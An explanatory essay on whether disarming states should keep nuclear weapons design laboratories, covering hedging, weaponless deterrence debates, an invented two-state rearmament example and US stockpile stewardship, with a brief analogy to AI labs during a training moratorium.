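# Keeping Weapons Design Laboratories After Nuclear Disarmament, and AI Research Labs During a Training Moratorium

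## What a weapons design laboratory does and why a disarming state might keep one

A nuclear weapons design laboratory designs nuclear warheads and judges whether they will work. Each of the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers has at least one, and each would have to decide what to do with it if it gave up its weapons. Because the laboratory's staff know how to make nuclear weapons, a state that scraps its warheads but keeps its laboratory could rearm faster than a state that scraps both. Strategists disagree about whether that head start makes disarmament safer or undermines it.

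Proposals for a training moratorium, an agreed halt on training AI models above a set scale or capability, raise a similar question about AI research labs. A lab that complied would still employ the people who could end the halt by resuming training, so an agreement has to settle whether the lab stays open and what it may work on.

### Laboratories, plants and stores

The American nuclear weapons complex has three laboratories, four production plants and a test site in Nevada, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2024). Los Alamos, founded in 1943, and Livermore, founded in 1952, designed the nuclear part of every American warhead. That part includes a first stage with a plutonium core, called the pit, and a second stage containing uranium and lithium. Sandia, the third laboratory, designs most of the other parts, including those that arm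 and fire the weapon, and fits the warhead to its missile or aircraft.

The plants build weapons from those designs. Y-12 in Tennessee makes the uranium and lithium parts and stores highly enriched uranium. Savannah River in South Carolina handles tritium, a short-lived material that modern warheads need, and Kansas City makes non-nuclear components. Pantex in Texas assembles and dismantles warheads and stores pits. The laboratories employ more than half of the people in the complex, about 33,000 of roughly 57,000, according to the Congressional Research Service.

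Russia designs warheads at Sarov and Snezhinsk and assembles them at Lesnoy and Trekhgorny, with materials and components from Ozersk (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, *Consolidating fissile materials in Russia’s nuclear complex*, 2009). China's design laboratory is the China Academy of Engineering Physics at Mianyang, and an institute in Beijing does research on warhead design for it (Hecker, *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, 2026). Britain designs and manufactures warheads at Aldermaston and assembles them at Burghfield (Federation of American Scientists, *Delays, Deferment, and Continuous At-Sea Deterrence*). In France, CESTA designs warheads and Valduc handles the nuclear materials and components (brochure from the French atomic energy commission, CEA, 2023).

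Laboratories and plants are less separate in practice than these lists suggest. Los Alamos is responsible for making pits as well as designing warheads. Aldermaston and its sister site handle warheads from first concept to disposal, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *AWE Aldermaston*. Sarov also did assembly work until 2003, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Experimental Physics (VNIIEF)*. A treaty that closed the plants but kept the laboratories would have to close parts of some of these sites and leave the rest open.

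### What a state can keep as it disarms

A hedge is a capability that a state keeps in case an agreement fails, a threat returns or a weapon proves faulty. When the United States cut its deployed forces after the Cold War, it stored many warheads that it could put back on missiles. Ford (2010) recounts in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* that the government called this policy "lead and hedge". Christopher Ford had been the American special representative for nuclear nonproliferation, and his paper is one of the fullest treatments of what a state would need to rebuild its arsenal.

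Hedges differ mainly in lead time, the time between a decision to rearm and the first usable weapon. Lead time can be very short. In 1993 James Woolsey, then director of the CIA, said that India and Pakistan could quickly assemble weapons from components, and that he saw little difference between a state with assembled weapons and one a few days away from having them.

A state can redeploy reserve warheads fastest, because they are stored complete and only have to be returned to their missiles or aircraft. Rebuilding weapons from stored components takes somewhat longer. Michael Mazarr, who edited a 1997 book on "virtual nuclear arsenals", envisaged states that took their forces apart and could rebuild a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. A state can also keep the nuclear material from old warheads, though making new weapons from it is slower still. France is now drawing on such material.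 After President Macron announced a larger arsenal in March 2026, his armed forces minister said that France had kept the uranium and plutonium from warheads it dismantled after the Cold War and had enough for the new ones, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *France can use its existing stock of fissile materials* (2026). Tritium was the exception and needed its own national programme.

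In 1993, two RAND analysts cited by Ford thought the major powers might plan to rebuild many hundreds of weapons, perhaps one or two thousand, within months. That would require production lines that were running or nearly so. A state that had kept a laboratory and its staff but no plants would take much longer, because it would have to build a factory first.

A state that keeps only archives has the weakest hedge. It still has the drawings, test records and computer codes, but nobody who has used them. It loses tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing and that documents cannot fully convey. American designers told Ford that their craft is partly an art and passes between generations by something like apprenticeship.

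How much the slower hedges matter depends on how far disarmament goes. Ford lists six possible meanings of "zero", from a handful of leftover weapons to a world where nobody wants them any more. Here it means a world in which no state has assembled nuclear weapons. A state can therefore be at zero while keeping its pits in one vault and the other parts in another, as long as it does not have even one finished bomb. This rules out the fastest hedge, the reserve warhead, and leaves reconstitution, the rebuilding of all or part of an arsenal. The laboratory matters more for reconstitution at zero than it does while thousands of warheads still exist.

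### What a laboratory adds, and what it cannot do alone

Part of a weapons design laboratory's job is to judge whether a warhead that has been in storage for thirty years will still work. The American laboratories have done this since 1992 through stockpile stewardship, which means maintaining and assessing warheads without nuclear explosive tests. A state that had given up its warheads but kept components would need the same work done, since it would be relying on parts that nobody had assembled for decades.

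Designers could also shorten the time needed to rebuild by preparing simpler warhead designs in advance. Cold War American warheads are compact and finely tuned, and Ford thinks them a poor choice for anyone who expects to rebuild quickly with inexperienced staff. One expert asked him whether the goal was to rebuild an F-22 from scratch or whether a biplane would do. A government that took rebuilding seriously might want the simpler designs ready before it gave up its last weapons. But it would then be designing new warheads while preparing to abolish them, and a rival could reasonably doubt that it would disarm.

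A state might also keep weapons experts because they can tell when someone else is rearming. An inspector who has never worked on a warhead may not recognise a half-built foreign programme, or one taking an unfamiliar technical route. Ford makes this argument under the heading "Set a Thief to Catch a Thief", and adds that the same experts would help to handle, dismantle and trace an illicit bomb if one turned up. This reason seems to me to avoid most objections to rebuilding, because a state could want these experts even if it had sworn never to build weapons again.

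A design laboratory cannot produce a weapon by itself. Without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, it can produce little besides designs and calculations, and even a state with plenty of both needs plants to shape them. *Responsive Infrastructure* (Scheber, 2025) describes a case in the United States that comes close to testing this. In the early 1990s, with funding falling and production lines idle, the Department of Energy chose to keep its laboratories healthy rather than modernise its plants. Its leaders argued that "the body will die without a head." The laboratories got world-class experimental facilities and some of the fastest computers anywhere. But the country, which once made between one and two thousand pits a year, has had no serial pit production since 1989, and the date for reaching eighty a year has slipped to about 2035.

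Scheber argues for faster modernisation, and a government would presumably build faster in an emergency than in peacetime. Even so, three large laboratories, ample plutonium and a great deal of money have not been enough to establish a production line in more than thirty years. The usefulness of such a laboratory at short notice depends heavily on what is stored in the vaults beside it.

### Capacity on purpose and capacity as a by-product

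Ford calls a state's capacity to rebuild nuclear weapons "Tier One" if the state keeps it as deliberate policy. He calls it "Tier Two" if the state has it anyway, because it runs a civilian nuclear industry and can enrich uranium or separate plutonium. He treats Tier Two as more or less inescapable, and cites one count that found at least three dozen countries were able to build a bomb by 1997.

Such a capacity can affect how other states behave, even if it is only a by-product. After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice hurried to Tokyo to reaffirm the alliance, and Japan's foreign minister said his country was "absolutely not considering" nuclear arms. Ford interprets this as Japan already benefiting from weapons it did not have.

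A warhead design laboratory kept after nuclear disarmament falls almost wholly under Tier One, deliberate capacity, because, unlike an enrichment plant, it isn't needed to generate electricity. Closing every such laboratory would still leave the by-product capacity of Tier Two in place, and Ford suggests that for this reason some deliberate capacity may be the "least worst" option for former nuclear powers. Brad Roberts, another analyst he cites, warned that other states would watch the deliberate programmes grow and turn their own by-product capacity into a deliberate one.

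### The same laboratory, seen from two sides

A state's case for keeping a weapons laboratory starts with the risk of breakout, a party's move, secret or open, to acquire what an agreement forbids. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, an early American plan for international control of atomic energy, dealt with a simple form of breakout, in which a government seizes an internationally run nuclear plant on its own soil and uses it to make bombs. After disarmament, even a small breakout would matter greatly, because a few hidden warheads, which change little between states that have thousands each, could be decisive when no other state has any. Herman Kahn, the Cold War strategist, argued that a country able to mobilise quickly could sign arms agreements with more confidence, since a cheater would have less to gain. Jonathan Schell later based a plan for abolition on weaponless deterrence,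 the idea that the known ability to rebuild weapons can itself deter breakout.

Ford (2010), in *Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?*, a short summary of his longer paper, says the main objection concerns crisis stability, the condition in which no side gains by striking or arming first in a crisis. Europe lacked this stability in 1914 because German war plans depended on moving before Russia had finished mobilising, so one power's preparations pushed the others towards war. Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist, feared that a race to rebuild nuclear weapons would create the same danger: "whoever gets the first few weapons will coerce or preempt."

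Schelling's argument is a problem for both camps, though. As Ford notes, it seems to apply to any disarmed world where people still know how to build the bomb, whether or not anyone has kept a laboratory. Closing the laboratories would slow the race to rearm, perhaps more for some states than for others, but would not rule it out.

The same laboratory can therefore reassure its owner and alarm a rival. Which effect is stronger may depend on how long rearming would take, how visible the laboratory's work is, whether both sides have similar capabilities, and what purpose the owner states.

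A short lead time lets the owner respond quickly to a cheater, but it also gives other states less warning if the owner cheats. A long lead time reassures neighbours more, but it leaves the owner without weapons for longer while it rebuilds. Some experts at the American weapons laboratories told Ford they worried that an aggressor might plan a quick war so that it would end before the victim could rebuild.

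Inspections might reassure a rival that a state was not rearming, but the inspection records would also show the rival what to attack. Mazarr thought that verification and survivability trade off "fairly directly" and was not sure anyone could resolve the conflict. A state that wanted to keep its design skills would also have to practice them, and practice can look much like actual weapons work. Nor do visits to a laboratory reveal much about its classified work. Hecker recounts that when a Chinese delegation toured Los Alamos in June 1979, it heard about solar energy and hot-rock geothermal power while its hosts carefully kept it away from anything classified.

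Two states could keep laboratories of equal size and still take very different amounts of time to rearm. Russia continually remanufactures its warheads, while the United States built its own once and then maintained them, so Russia can probably make far more pits a year. Skills may also fade faster in one country than in another. Ford doubts that any treaty could make rearmament times equal, given how much they depend on secret designs, military procedure and money.

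A laboratory's stated purpose is perhaps the hardest of these for an outsider to check, because the designers who would recognise another country's breakout would also carry out their own country's. The 1946 plan partly addressed this by placing research on atomic explosives inside the international authority, so that the body policing the ban would also have been the best informed about them.

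## Schell's 1984 proposal to deter with the ability to rebuild

Jonathan Schell, a staff writer at the New Yorker, wrote two books about nuclear weapons late in the Cold War arms race. By 1986 the United States and the Soviet Union had 64,000 warheads between them, according to The New Republic. In the second book, *The Abolition* (1984), Schell tried to work out how states could give up these weapons without first setting up a world government, which he thought hardly any of them wanted.

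Schell argues that deterrence would continue after the last warhead was dismantled: "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation." Nobody can make the world forget how to build a bomb, so any industrial state could cheat on abolition, but the states it threatened could use the same knowledge to rearm. The cheater would soon face arsenals like its own, and the world would return to something like the Cold War balance of terror. A government that expected this would see little reason to cheat.

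Knowledge alone is a weak deterrent if the victim needs years to turn it into weapons. Schell therefore wanted the treaty to permit and regulate "considerable preparations for the manufacture of nuclear arms", so that each major power would have a defined level of readiness to rearm. A design laboratory would fit among those preparations, since someone has to keep the blueprints usable.

The lead time would depend on the level of readiness negotiators chose. McFarlane (1984) explains in a review of *The Abolition* that Schell saw disarmament as a way to gain time. Taking warheads off their missiles delays annihilation by the time it takes to put them back, and dismantling them delays it by months or even years.

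Schell added two conditions. States would need large, tested and openly deployed defences, which would face only the small, untested force that a cheater could build in secret. Their capacity to rearm would also have to survive a first strike. He didn't want a world police force. A critical review in The New York Review of Books quotes a passage in which he says each nation would keep to the agreement because it knew that a breakdown would help nobody. The reviewer asked whose status quo this would freeze, and found no answer in the book.

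Some of Schell's allies in the peace movement disliked the plan because it still relied on deterrence. McFarlane was disappointed that a book about abolition followed the military planners' own thinking. Harald Müller, a German disarmament scholar, later objected that virtual arsenals would preserve a class of "arsenal-keepers" with an interest in preventing final abolition. A permanent weapons laboratory would employ many such people.

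### Kahn's mobilisation base and Mazarr's virtual arsenals

Herman Kahn had argued since 1960 that the ability to mobilise quickly makes arms agreements safer. He called the industrial and technical capacity for this a mobilisation base, and thought that because of it, any Soviet leaders who considered cheating would face a faster American arms race. Schell wanted this capacity to replace existing weapons, whereas Kahn had meant it to supplement them.

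Kahn also saw that a state has to design for mobilisation in advance. His example was the M-60 tank's turret. The best turret was a single casting, but only a few foundries could make one. A turret made in several pieces would perform slightly worse, but a country at war could cast the pieces almost anywhere.

Michael Mazarr's 1997 proposal for virtual arsenals would have let states keep much more than Schell's factories and blueprints. They would keep missiles, guidance sets, nuclear material and warheads, which is why his lead times were so short. Some versions would leave complete warheads in storage, and so would not eliminate nuclear weapons. A laboratory would mostly look after existing parts under Mazarr's proposal, but under Schell's it would probably have to help make new weapons.

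### Schelling's race to rearm

Thomas Schelling first took up the subject in a 1962 article, "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament". He returned to it after Henry Kissinger and three other American elder statesmen had made abolition respectable in Washington. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) complained that he had not seen anyone ask what would happen in a major war after abolition. The world had no nuclear weapons in 1939 either, and the United States invented, built and used them before the war ended. In another such war, governments would not have to invent them first.

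Once war looked likely, every government would have to assume that the others were rearming, and so would start rearming itself. Schelling asked what the winner of the race would do. It might use its first weapons on the enemy's nuclear facilities while it went on building more. It might threaten to attack unless the enemy let in inspectors or "saboteurs" to dismantle its programme, or it might strike the enemy's leadership and demand surrender. He noted that all of this would be in the interest of self-defence. In a later version of the argument, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), the temptation to rearm first would be much greater than in the Second World War, because few people at the time understood what nuclear weapons could do.

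Kahn shared this worry despite his faith in mobilisation. He thought a state that got well ahead in a rearmament race might believe it was performing "a great public service" by destroying its opponent before a new balance of terror could form.

Schell considered a government at peace, deciding whether to cheat by weighing a secret programme against the response it would provoke. Schelling was thinking of a government already at war and perhaps losing, which has less to fear from provoking anyone. Weaponless deterrence could work well against a peacetime cheater and still fail in a war.

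Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, a reply on the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's blog, argued that Schelling overrated the bomb. Drawing on Ward Wilson's work, he wrote that destroying cities has never won a war. Sherman burned Atlanta, but the American Civil War ended only when the Confederate armies faced certain defeat, and a handful of nuclear weapons is of little use against armies. The powers would also have to accept the bomb's limited usefulness before they disarmed, and by then they would have set up a swift conventional response to violations.

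The point about cities may be right, but it overlooks the first use Schelling listed, which was to strike the enemy's laboratories and plants. A state that did this would only need to remain the sole nuclear power long enough to build more bombs, even if its first few couldn't win the war. Bollfrass is more convincing when he says that governments would weigh the drawbacks before rearming and that they could resist the urge to strike first. The strength of that urge would depend on what a first strike could achieve.

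Mazarr answered that states were "highly unlikely" to adopt doctrines of launching weapons as they reassembled them. Ford doubts that a written doctrine would hold anyone back. Whatever its peacetime doctrine, the first state to rebuild would have a strong reason to attack during the short period when only it had weapons, unless its rival's capacity to rebuild were invulnerable.

Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command systems, thought a race to rebuild would become less dangerous as it went on. The first rebuilt forces to go on alert, together with inactive weapons that an enemy could not reach, would act as "ballast". He noted that the Soviet Union had raised its alert levels in several Cold War crises without American intelligence noticing. Ford calls the ballast argument an astonishing concession and asks why anyone would get rid of ready weapons if they steady a crisis.

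Ford's rejoinder weakens Blair's account of a crisis more than it weakens the case for abolition. An abolitionist could accept a more dangerous crisis once in several decades in exchange for having no weapons on alert in between, though this is a bet that serious crises will be that rare. Blair also conceded that crews without recent practice at fitting warheads to missiles would make more mistakes. Schelling himself tentatively suggested that rivals might agree on a joint crash rearmament, with inspectors checking that each side built only a minimum deterrent.

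### Whether unfinished weapons can deter

Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who thought nuclear weapons generally kept the peace, rejected Schell's slogan. He wrote that "factories cannot deter factories from producing their goods" and argued that only finished weapons could.

Schell could reply that a rival's factory removes the advantage of cheating even if it doesn't prevent cheating. The reply works only if the victim survives until its own weapons are ready, and Waltz thought an aggressor would exploit that period. He revived a Cold War scenario called the "Hamburg grab", in which a state breaks out of the agreement, quickly seizes a city or province, and stops there. Once the victim had rebuilt its arsenal, it would have to threaten nuclear war to recover that one place, and the aggressor may not believe the threat.

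Defences could make the interval less dangerous. Keith Payne, an American strategist, argued that they would reduce what a violator could gain before others had rearmed, and would help to protect the facilities needed for rearming. Michael Brown, another contributor to Mazarr's book, thought a treaty might have to ban defences, because a violator's own defences might stop a small rebuilt arsenal. Müller suggested limiting each country's missile defences so that the other powers' combined missiles could easily overwhelm them, which assumes that those powers would act together. Ford concludes that defences might help a little but could also force states to plan for larger, more expensive arsenals.

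Waltz also doubted that the ability to rebuild would protect allies. Many people doubted that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend its allies even when it had thousands of them, and he expected a promise to build some later to "find no credit abroad." The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz, however, thought a state that couldn't rebuild could rely on an alliance with one that could.

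Ford also objects that weaponless deterrence assumes states want nuclear weapons only to deter other nuclear weapons, a problem he says the literature had hardly discussed. A state that fears a neighbour's stronger army may want them for protection against that army. It might even prefer a world where everyone rearms to one where it remains vulnerable to its neighbour, in which case the prospect of others rearming would not deter it.

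### An invented example with two unequal states

In Schelling's view, the important thing about a disarmed state is its schedule of how many weapons it could produce and by when. Writing out such schedules makes Schell's argument easier to test. All the numbers here are invented.

Suppose two rivals, Arden and Borland, have no nuclear weapons, and a treaty lets each keep a laboratory, a small plant and a store of nuclear material. Arden needs 8 weeks to make its first usable weapon and can then build 2 a week. Borland needs 20 weeks and can then build 1 a week. Each takes 6 weeks to notice that the other has started building and decide to respond.

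If Arden cheats, it has its first weapon in week 8. Borland detects the cheating and starts work in week 6, and has its first weapon in week 26. Arden therefore has a monopoly for 18 weeks, and by the end of it has built 37 weapons to Borland's 1. The monopoly lasts for the detection delay (6 weeks) plus the victim's lead time (20 weeks), minus the cheater's lead time (8 weeks).

If Borland cheats, it can't have a weapon before week 20. Arden notices in week 6 and has its own by week 14, before Borland can finish. Even if Arden took 12 weeks to notice, it would have a weapon as soon as Borland did. Schell's mechanism thus works well against Borland but poorly against Arden. It also gives Arden, the honest party in this case, a 6-week monopoly, and Borland can only hope that Arden won't take advantage of it.

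The next table shows what happens when Arden cheats under different conditions. In the last two rows, Arden uses its first weapon to destroy Borland's laboratory and plant, which delays Borland by 40 weeks.

| Conditions | Arden's first weapon | Borland's first weapon | Arden's monopoly | Weapons Arden has built by the end of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | Week 8 | Week 26 | 18 weeks | 37 |
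| Borland responds at once | Week 8 | Week 20 | 12 weeks | 25 |
| Borland takes 14 weeks to respond | Week 8 | Week 34 | 26 weeks | 53 |
| Both lead times are 8 weeks | Week 8 | Week 14 | 6 weeks | 13 |
| Both lead times are 20 weeks | Week 20 | Week 26 | 6 weeks | 13 |
| Original numbers, with a strike | Week 8 | Week 66 | 58 weeks | 117 |
| Both lead times are 20 weeks, with a strike | Week 20 | Week 66 | 46 weeks | 93 |

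With the original numbers, Borland can still answer if, for 18 weeks, its army avoids defeat, its laboratory and plant keep working, and its government refuses to give in while Arden has the only bombs. If Arden's leaders expect Borland to manage this, they may decide that a temporary lead is not worthwhile. Perfect inspection would not remove the monopoly, because Borland would still need 12 weeks more than Arden.

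A 14-week delay is plausible even if inspectors find the evidence early. David Kay, who led weapons inspections in Iraq, argued that governments often avoid finding violations because they don't want to face the choices that follow. He cited the Allied inspectors who ignored German breaches of the Treaty of Versailles. Peter Wilson, one of the RAND analysts who had studied virtual abolition, wondered which American president would restart weapons production if doing so might set off rearmament around the world. Mazarr feared that legislatures and pressure groups would slow democracies down and give dictatorships an advantage.

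If both states have the same lead time, the cheater's monopoly lasts only as long as the detection delay, whether that lead time is 8 weeks or 20. But with 20 weeks, Borland learns of the cheating 14 weeks before Arden has a bomb, instead of 2, and can spend that time on diplomacy, calling in allies or preparing its army. A treaty that held both states to the longer lead time would therefore give more time to stop a breakout without nuclear weapons, as long as inspectors noticed it just as early. Neither state would have much protection against a conventional war that ended within those 20 weeks.

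Build rates matter less at first than later. Mazarr thought long-term differences in capacity were an easy problem, because a lead of a few hundred weapons would not let either side disarm the other in a first strike. Ford is unconvinced, because a few hundred weapons could make a great difference against some countries and a gap in capacity may also mean a delay at the start. The example supports his second point, since Mazarr's argument applies only once both sides have weapons that can survive an attack, and Borland has none for 26 weeks.

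A successful strike on the laboratory and plant changes the result far more than anything else in the table. Even equal lead times don't help Borland much, because Arden's 6-week head start is enough for the attack. Borland's leaders can foresee the attack. In week 6 of the original case, they learn that Arden is 2 weeks from a bomb. If they have conventional missiles that can reach Arden's plant, they have a strong reason to fire them that week, and Borland would then start the war even though it kept the treaty.

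### Laboratories and plants as targets

Schell wrote that the most important question about a disarmed world was whether a state could defeat or blackmail another through sudden rearmament or military action. Blair set the demanding standard that some of a virtual arsenal should survive a surprise nuclear attack even if inspectors had given no warning of a breakout.

Drell and Jeanloz thought engineers could largely protect a state's ability to rebuild its weapons. They argued that tunnelling is cheap and effective enough for states to bury and spread out what they need. Ford replied that even if a state's vaults survive, rebuilding also requires working plants, delivery systems, communications and roads between them, so the state has to protect the whole system.

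He compares two ways of keeping a submarine missile. If the missile is armed and on patrol, an enemy has to find and destroy it or the submarine, which is very hard. If the warhead is in pieces in one place, the missile is in another and the submarine is tied up in port, the enemy can attack whichever is most vulnerable. Schelling described the same effect as a perverse kind of dispersal, because it gives an enemy more targets and the loss of any one of them keeps the missile from being used.

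The present American complex would do badly by this standard. Staff at the weapons laboratories told Ford that a simple conventional attack on the Pantex assembly plant would immediately cripple the whole system. A state planning to rely on rebuilding would need expensive duplicate sites. Ford sees one possible benefit in the cost, since only a few rich countries could afford a credible capability.

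Dispersal also faces the conflict Mazarr saw between verification and survivability. A state that spreads its components over dozens of sites must either hide them from inspectors or show rivals where to aim. Schelling expected intelligence agencies in a disarmed world to give top priority to finding the enemy's nuclear mobilisation bases and judging how ready they were. Doubt about hidden sites would encourage states to make more preparations of their own, which Ford warns could make verification even harder.

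Deep burial is perhaps the best solution, since a tunnel protects what is inside even when everyone knows where it is, and inspectors could visit a buried plant as easily as one on the surface. But known tunnels would give a cheater a reason to include earth-penetrating weapons among the first nuclear weapons it built, and the people who work in the tunnels would still be vulnerable at home. A laboratory is especially hard to protect this way, because its most valuable asset is its staff, and a state can't keep several thousand scientists underground for decades in case of an attack.

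### A few weapons instead of none

Michael Quinlan, a senior defence official who did much to shape British nuclear policy, preferred a few small arsenals to none. A surviving arsenal would remove much of the danger in the Arden and Borland example. If Borland had kept 20 weapons that Arden could not destroy, Arden's first bomb would not give it a monopoly, and Borland would not need to win a race.

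Kahn had argued for stopping short of zero because a few hidden warheads matter less when other states still have many of their own. But he favoured forces large enough to absorb the discovery of a hidden cache, and a very small arsenal might not be. The 1993 RAND study combined the two approaches in its "virtual abolition", which would leave each power a small number of weapons to deter a nuclear attack on its homeland, and production capacity as insurance against breakout.

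Small arsenals have dangers that a comparison of races leaves out. In *The Power of Abolition*, a later response to a disarmament study by George Perkovich and James Acton, Schell argued that strategists listed the dangers of a disarmed world without weighing them against those of the present one. Israel's arsenal, for example, protects it but also gives Iran and other neighbours a reason to want their own. If a few states kept small arsenals permanently, some of that incentive would remain.

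By then Schell was putting more weight on political commitment than on readiness to rearm, but he had not dropped rearmament. He wrote that if Russia broke an abolition treaty, other countries could stop it only by going back to nuclear weapons. He also wanted disarmament to continue "below zero", with further steps to strengthen the new order and finally a law making possession of a nuclear weapon a crime against humanity. Though he did not say so, these steps might well include closing the laboratories that his earlier plan could have kept open.

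Ford suspects that states that distrusted each other would find weaponless deterrence too dangerous to accept, and that by the time they trusted each other enough to accept it, they might no longer need it. Mazarr disagreed, and said the major powers need only see one another much as they did just after the Cold War. Even that is a demanding condition, because relations among them were unusually good in those years.

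## The American laboratories after nuclear testing stopped

The United States conducted its last nuclear test in September 1992. Since then its three weapons laboratories have worked without nuclear tests, the experiments their designers had relied on most. Although it kept thousands of warheads rather than disarming, the country is perhaps the best-documented case of a state that accepted a limit on weapons work while deliberately keeping the people who could undo that limit.

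### How the laboratories came to accept a test ban

Congress forced the halt with a 1992 law sponsored by Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell. The law suspended testing for nine months and required a complete stop by 30 September 1996 if other countries had stopped by then, according to Arms Control Today's *Decision to End US Nuclear Testing* (2019). President Clinton adopted that goal and set out to negotiate a worldwide ban. In the spring of 1993, a British warhead was ready in Nevada for a test code-named Icecap, which never took place.

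Livermore's scientists had argued against such a halt. In a 1987 report to Congress, excerpted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive*, George Miller, Paul Brown and Carol Alonso wrote that a third of the designs deployed since 1958 had needed further nuclear tests to resolve problems, and that testing had revealed the problem in three-quarters of those cases. Two recent warheads had produced less than their predicted yield, and nobody could explain why. The three scientists thought designers' judgement might fade in as little as three to five years without tests, as they said it had during the moratorium of 1958 to 1961.

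They also listed measures that they thought would slow the loss of expertise but not stop it, including larger facilities for non-nuclear experiments, a new fusion facility and better computers. In the years after testing ended, the government paid for most of these measures under a programme it called science-based stockpile stewardship.

In *Remarks Announcing a Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban*, Clinton (1995) committed the United States to a ban on nuclear explosions of any size. He said the energy secretary and the laboratory directors had assured him they could maintain the deterrent without tests. He tied the stewardship programme to a new certification of the stockpile, in which the directors would have to renew their assurance every year, and asked Congress to support the programme for at least a decade.

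The laboratories got a large science programme in place of their tests, and the president got a technical endorsement to take to the Senate. It is hard to know how much of the change in the directors' judgement was due to the merits and how much to the offer. The Cold War had also ended by then, which removed much of the demand for new designs that needed testing.

Clinton made American participation conditional on six safeguards. The White House's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Safeguards* (1997) gives them as follows:

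- a stewardship programme, with a broad range of continuing experiments, to keep confidence in the active stockpile high
- modern laboratories, with programmes in "theoretical and exploratory nuclear technology" that would attract and keep scientists
- the basic ability to resume testing if the treaty ceased to bind the United States
- research to improve monitoring of the treaty
- intelligence on other countries' arsenals and weapons programmes
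- readiness to leave the treaty and test, if the secretaries of defence and energy told the president that they could no longer certify a critical type of warhead with high confidence

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had already asked for safeguards when they supported the 1963 treaty that banned all but underground tests. These included an aggressive test programme and the upkeep of the laboratories. After 1996 the laboratories had to work without nuclear tests.

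These safeguards were national policy, not part of the treaty, so other signatories had no say in how far they went. "Exploratory" research covers more than maintaining old warheads. The withdrawal condition also gave the laboratory directors unusual influence, because their advice on one type of warhead could help end American participation. Clinton said he believed no president would have to withdraw.

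The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, after a debate about whether the United States could maintain its weapons without tests and whether it could catch others cheating. But the country has kept to its moratorium. The laboratories therefore received what the bargain promised them, even though it failed to secure the treaty.

### What stewardship involves each year

The cycle begins with surveillance, in which technicians take a sample of warheads apart and look for signs of ageing or faulty manufacture. When they find a flaw, designers have to decide whether it matters, since the same flaw may be harmless in one component and serious in another.

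Designers can't test a warhead by exploding it, so they model it on a computer, using what they know from 1,030 past American tests. Brandon Williams heads the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the laboratories and plants. He said in *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* (2026) that the agency's main supercomputer, El Capitan, can perform 1.8 quintillion calculations a second.

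Scientists then check the models against experiments. In subcritical experiments, held underground in Nevada, they use chemical explosives to compress plutonium without setting off a self-sustaining chain reaction. At Livermore's National Ignition Facility, lasers heat and compress tiny amounts of fusion fuel to conditions like those in an exploding warhead. In April 2025 one shot released 8.6 megajoules of energy from 2.08 megajoules of laser light. Williams told senators in May 2026 that NNSA carries out "more than a thousand" non-explosive tests, according to the Russian state agency TASS.

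At the end of each year, the laboratory directors and the head of US Strategic Command, who would direct the weapons in a war, assess the stockpile, and a report goes to the president and Congress. At the same hearing, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that they had again certified the weapons as reliable.

Thirty years of favourable reports are reassuring, but outsiders cannot check them directly. As the Livermore scientists pointed out in 1987, only a nuclear test gives data on how a whole warhead package performs. The people making the assessment also work for institutions that depend on the programme's funding.

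The weapons complex now employs about 60,000 people, according to the Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The department asked for $27.4 billion for weapons work in the 2027 financial year. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) puts the increase over 2026 at 35 percent. The increase is about 13 percent if the 2026 total includes $3.9 billion from a separate law, most of which NNSA planned to commit that year.

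Research of the kind that stewardship relies on accounts for about $4.6 billion of the request:

| Programme | What it pays for | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment Science | Experiments on weapon materials and performance, including subcritical ones | $1.5 billion |
| Inertial Confinement Fusion | The National Ignition Facility and related research | $914 million |
| Advanced Simulation and Computing | Weapons codes and supercomputers | $910 million |
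| Rapid and Advanced Capabilities | Design and prototypes of new weapon systems | $499 million |
| Engineering and manufacturing technology | Tools to qualify components, and new production methods | About $740 million |

Modernising the plants would cost $8.8 billion, nearly twice as much as all this research. In the early 1990s, by contrast, the department had given its laboratories priority over its plants.

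Even this well-funded programme has had trouble with its experiments. In April 2026 Representative Susie Lee of Nevada warned that unstable funding could delay improvements to the underground test beds, according to Defense Daily's *Energy Secretary Stresses Importance Of NNSS And Non-Explosive Tests* (2026). A state with no warheads left might find it even harder to fund such facilities every year.

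### Whether stewardship provokes rivals

Defenders of stewardship compare it with a return to testing. The United States has carried out far more tests than any other country, including Russia (715), France (210), Britain (45) and China (45), so a worldwide halt preserves an American lead in knowledge. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reported that specialists agreed other countries would follow an American return to full testing and use it to catch up. Stewardship makes the halt easier to defend in Washington, because a president who trusts the yearly assessment has no technical reason to resume testing.

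Stewart Prager, an emeritus professor at Princeton, and Denisse Córdova Carrizales, a doctoral student at MIT, think this comparison leaves out the programme's effects abroad. In *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship's science diminish global security?* (2026), they argue that stewardship contributes to an arms race. The test ban was supposed to slow the improvement of nuclear weapons by limiting what states could learn about them. They believe the United States now learns more from its laboratories than it did from test explosions, and that this follows the treaty's wording but defeats its purpose.

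Stewardship was already under way when Clinton announced the zero-yield ban in August 1995, and he made the program a condition of American participation. The treaty opened for signature a year later, so the countries that signed had fair notice of what the United States intended. Prager and Córdova Carrizales make a stronger argument when they say that a ban on explosions does much less to stop weapons development than the treaty's preamble suggests.

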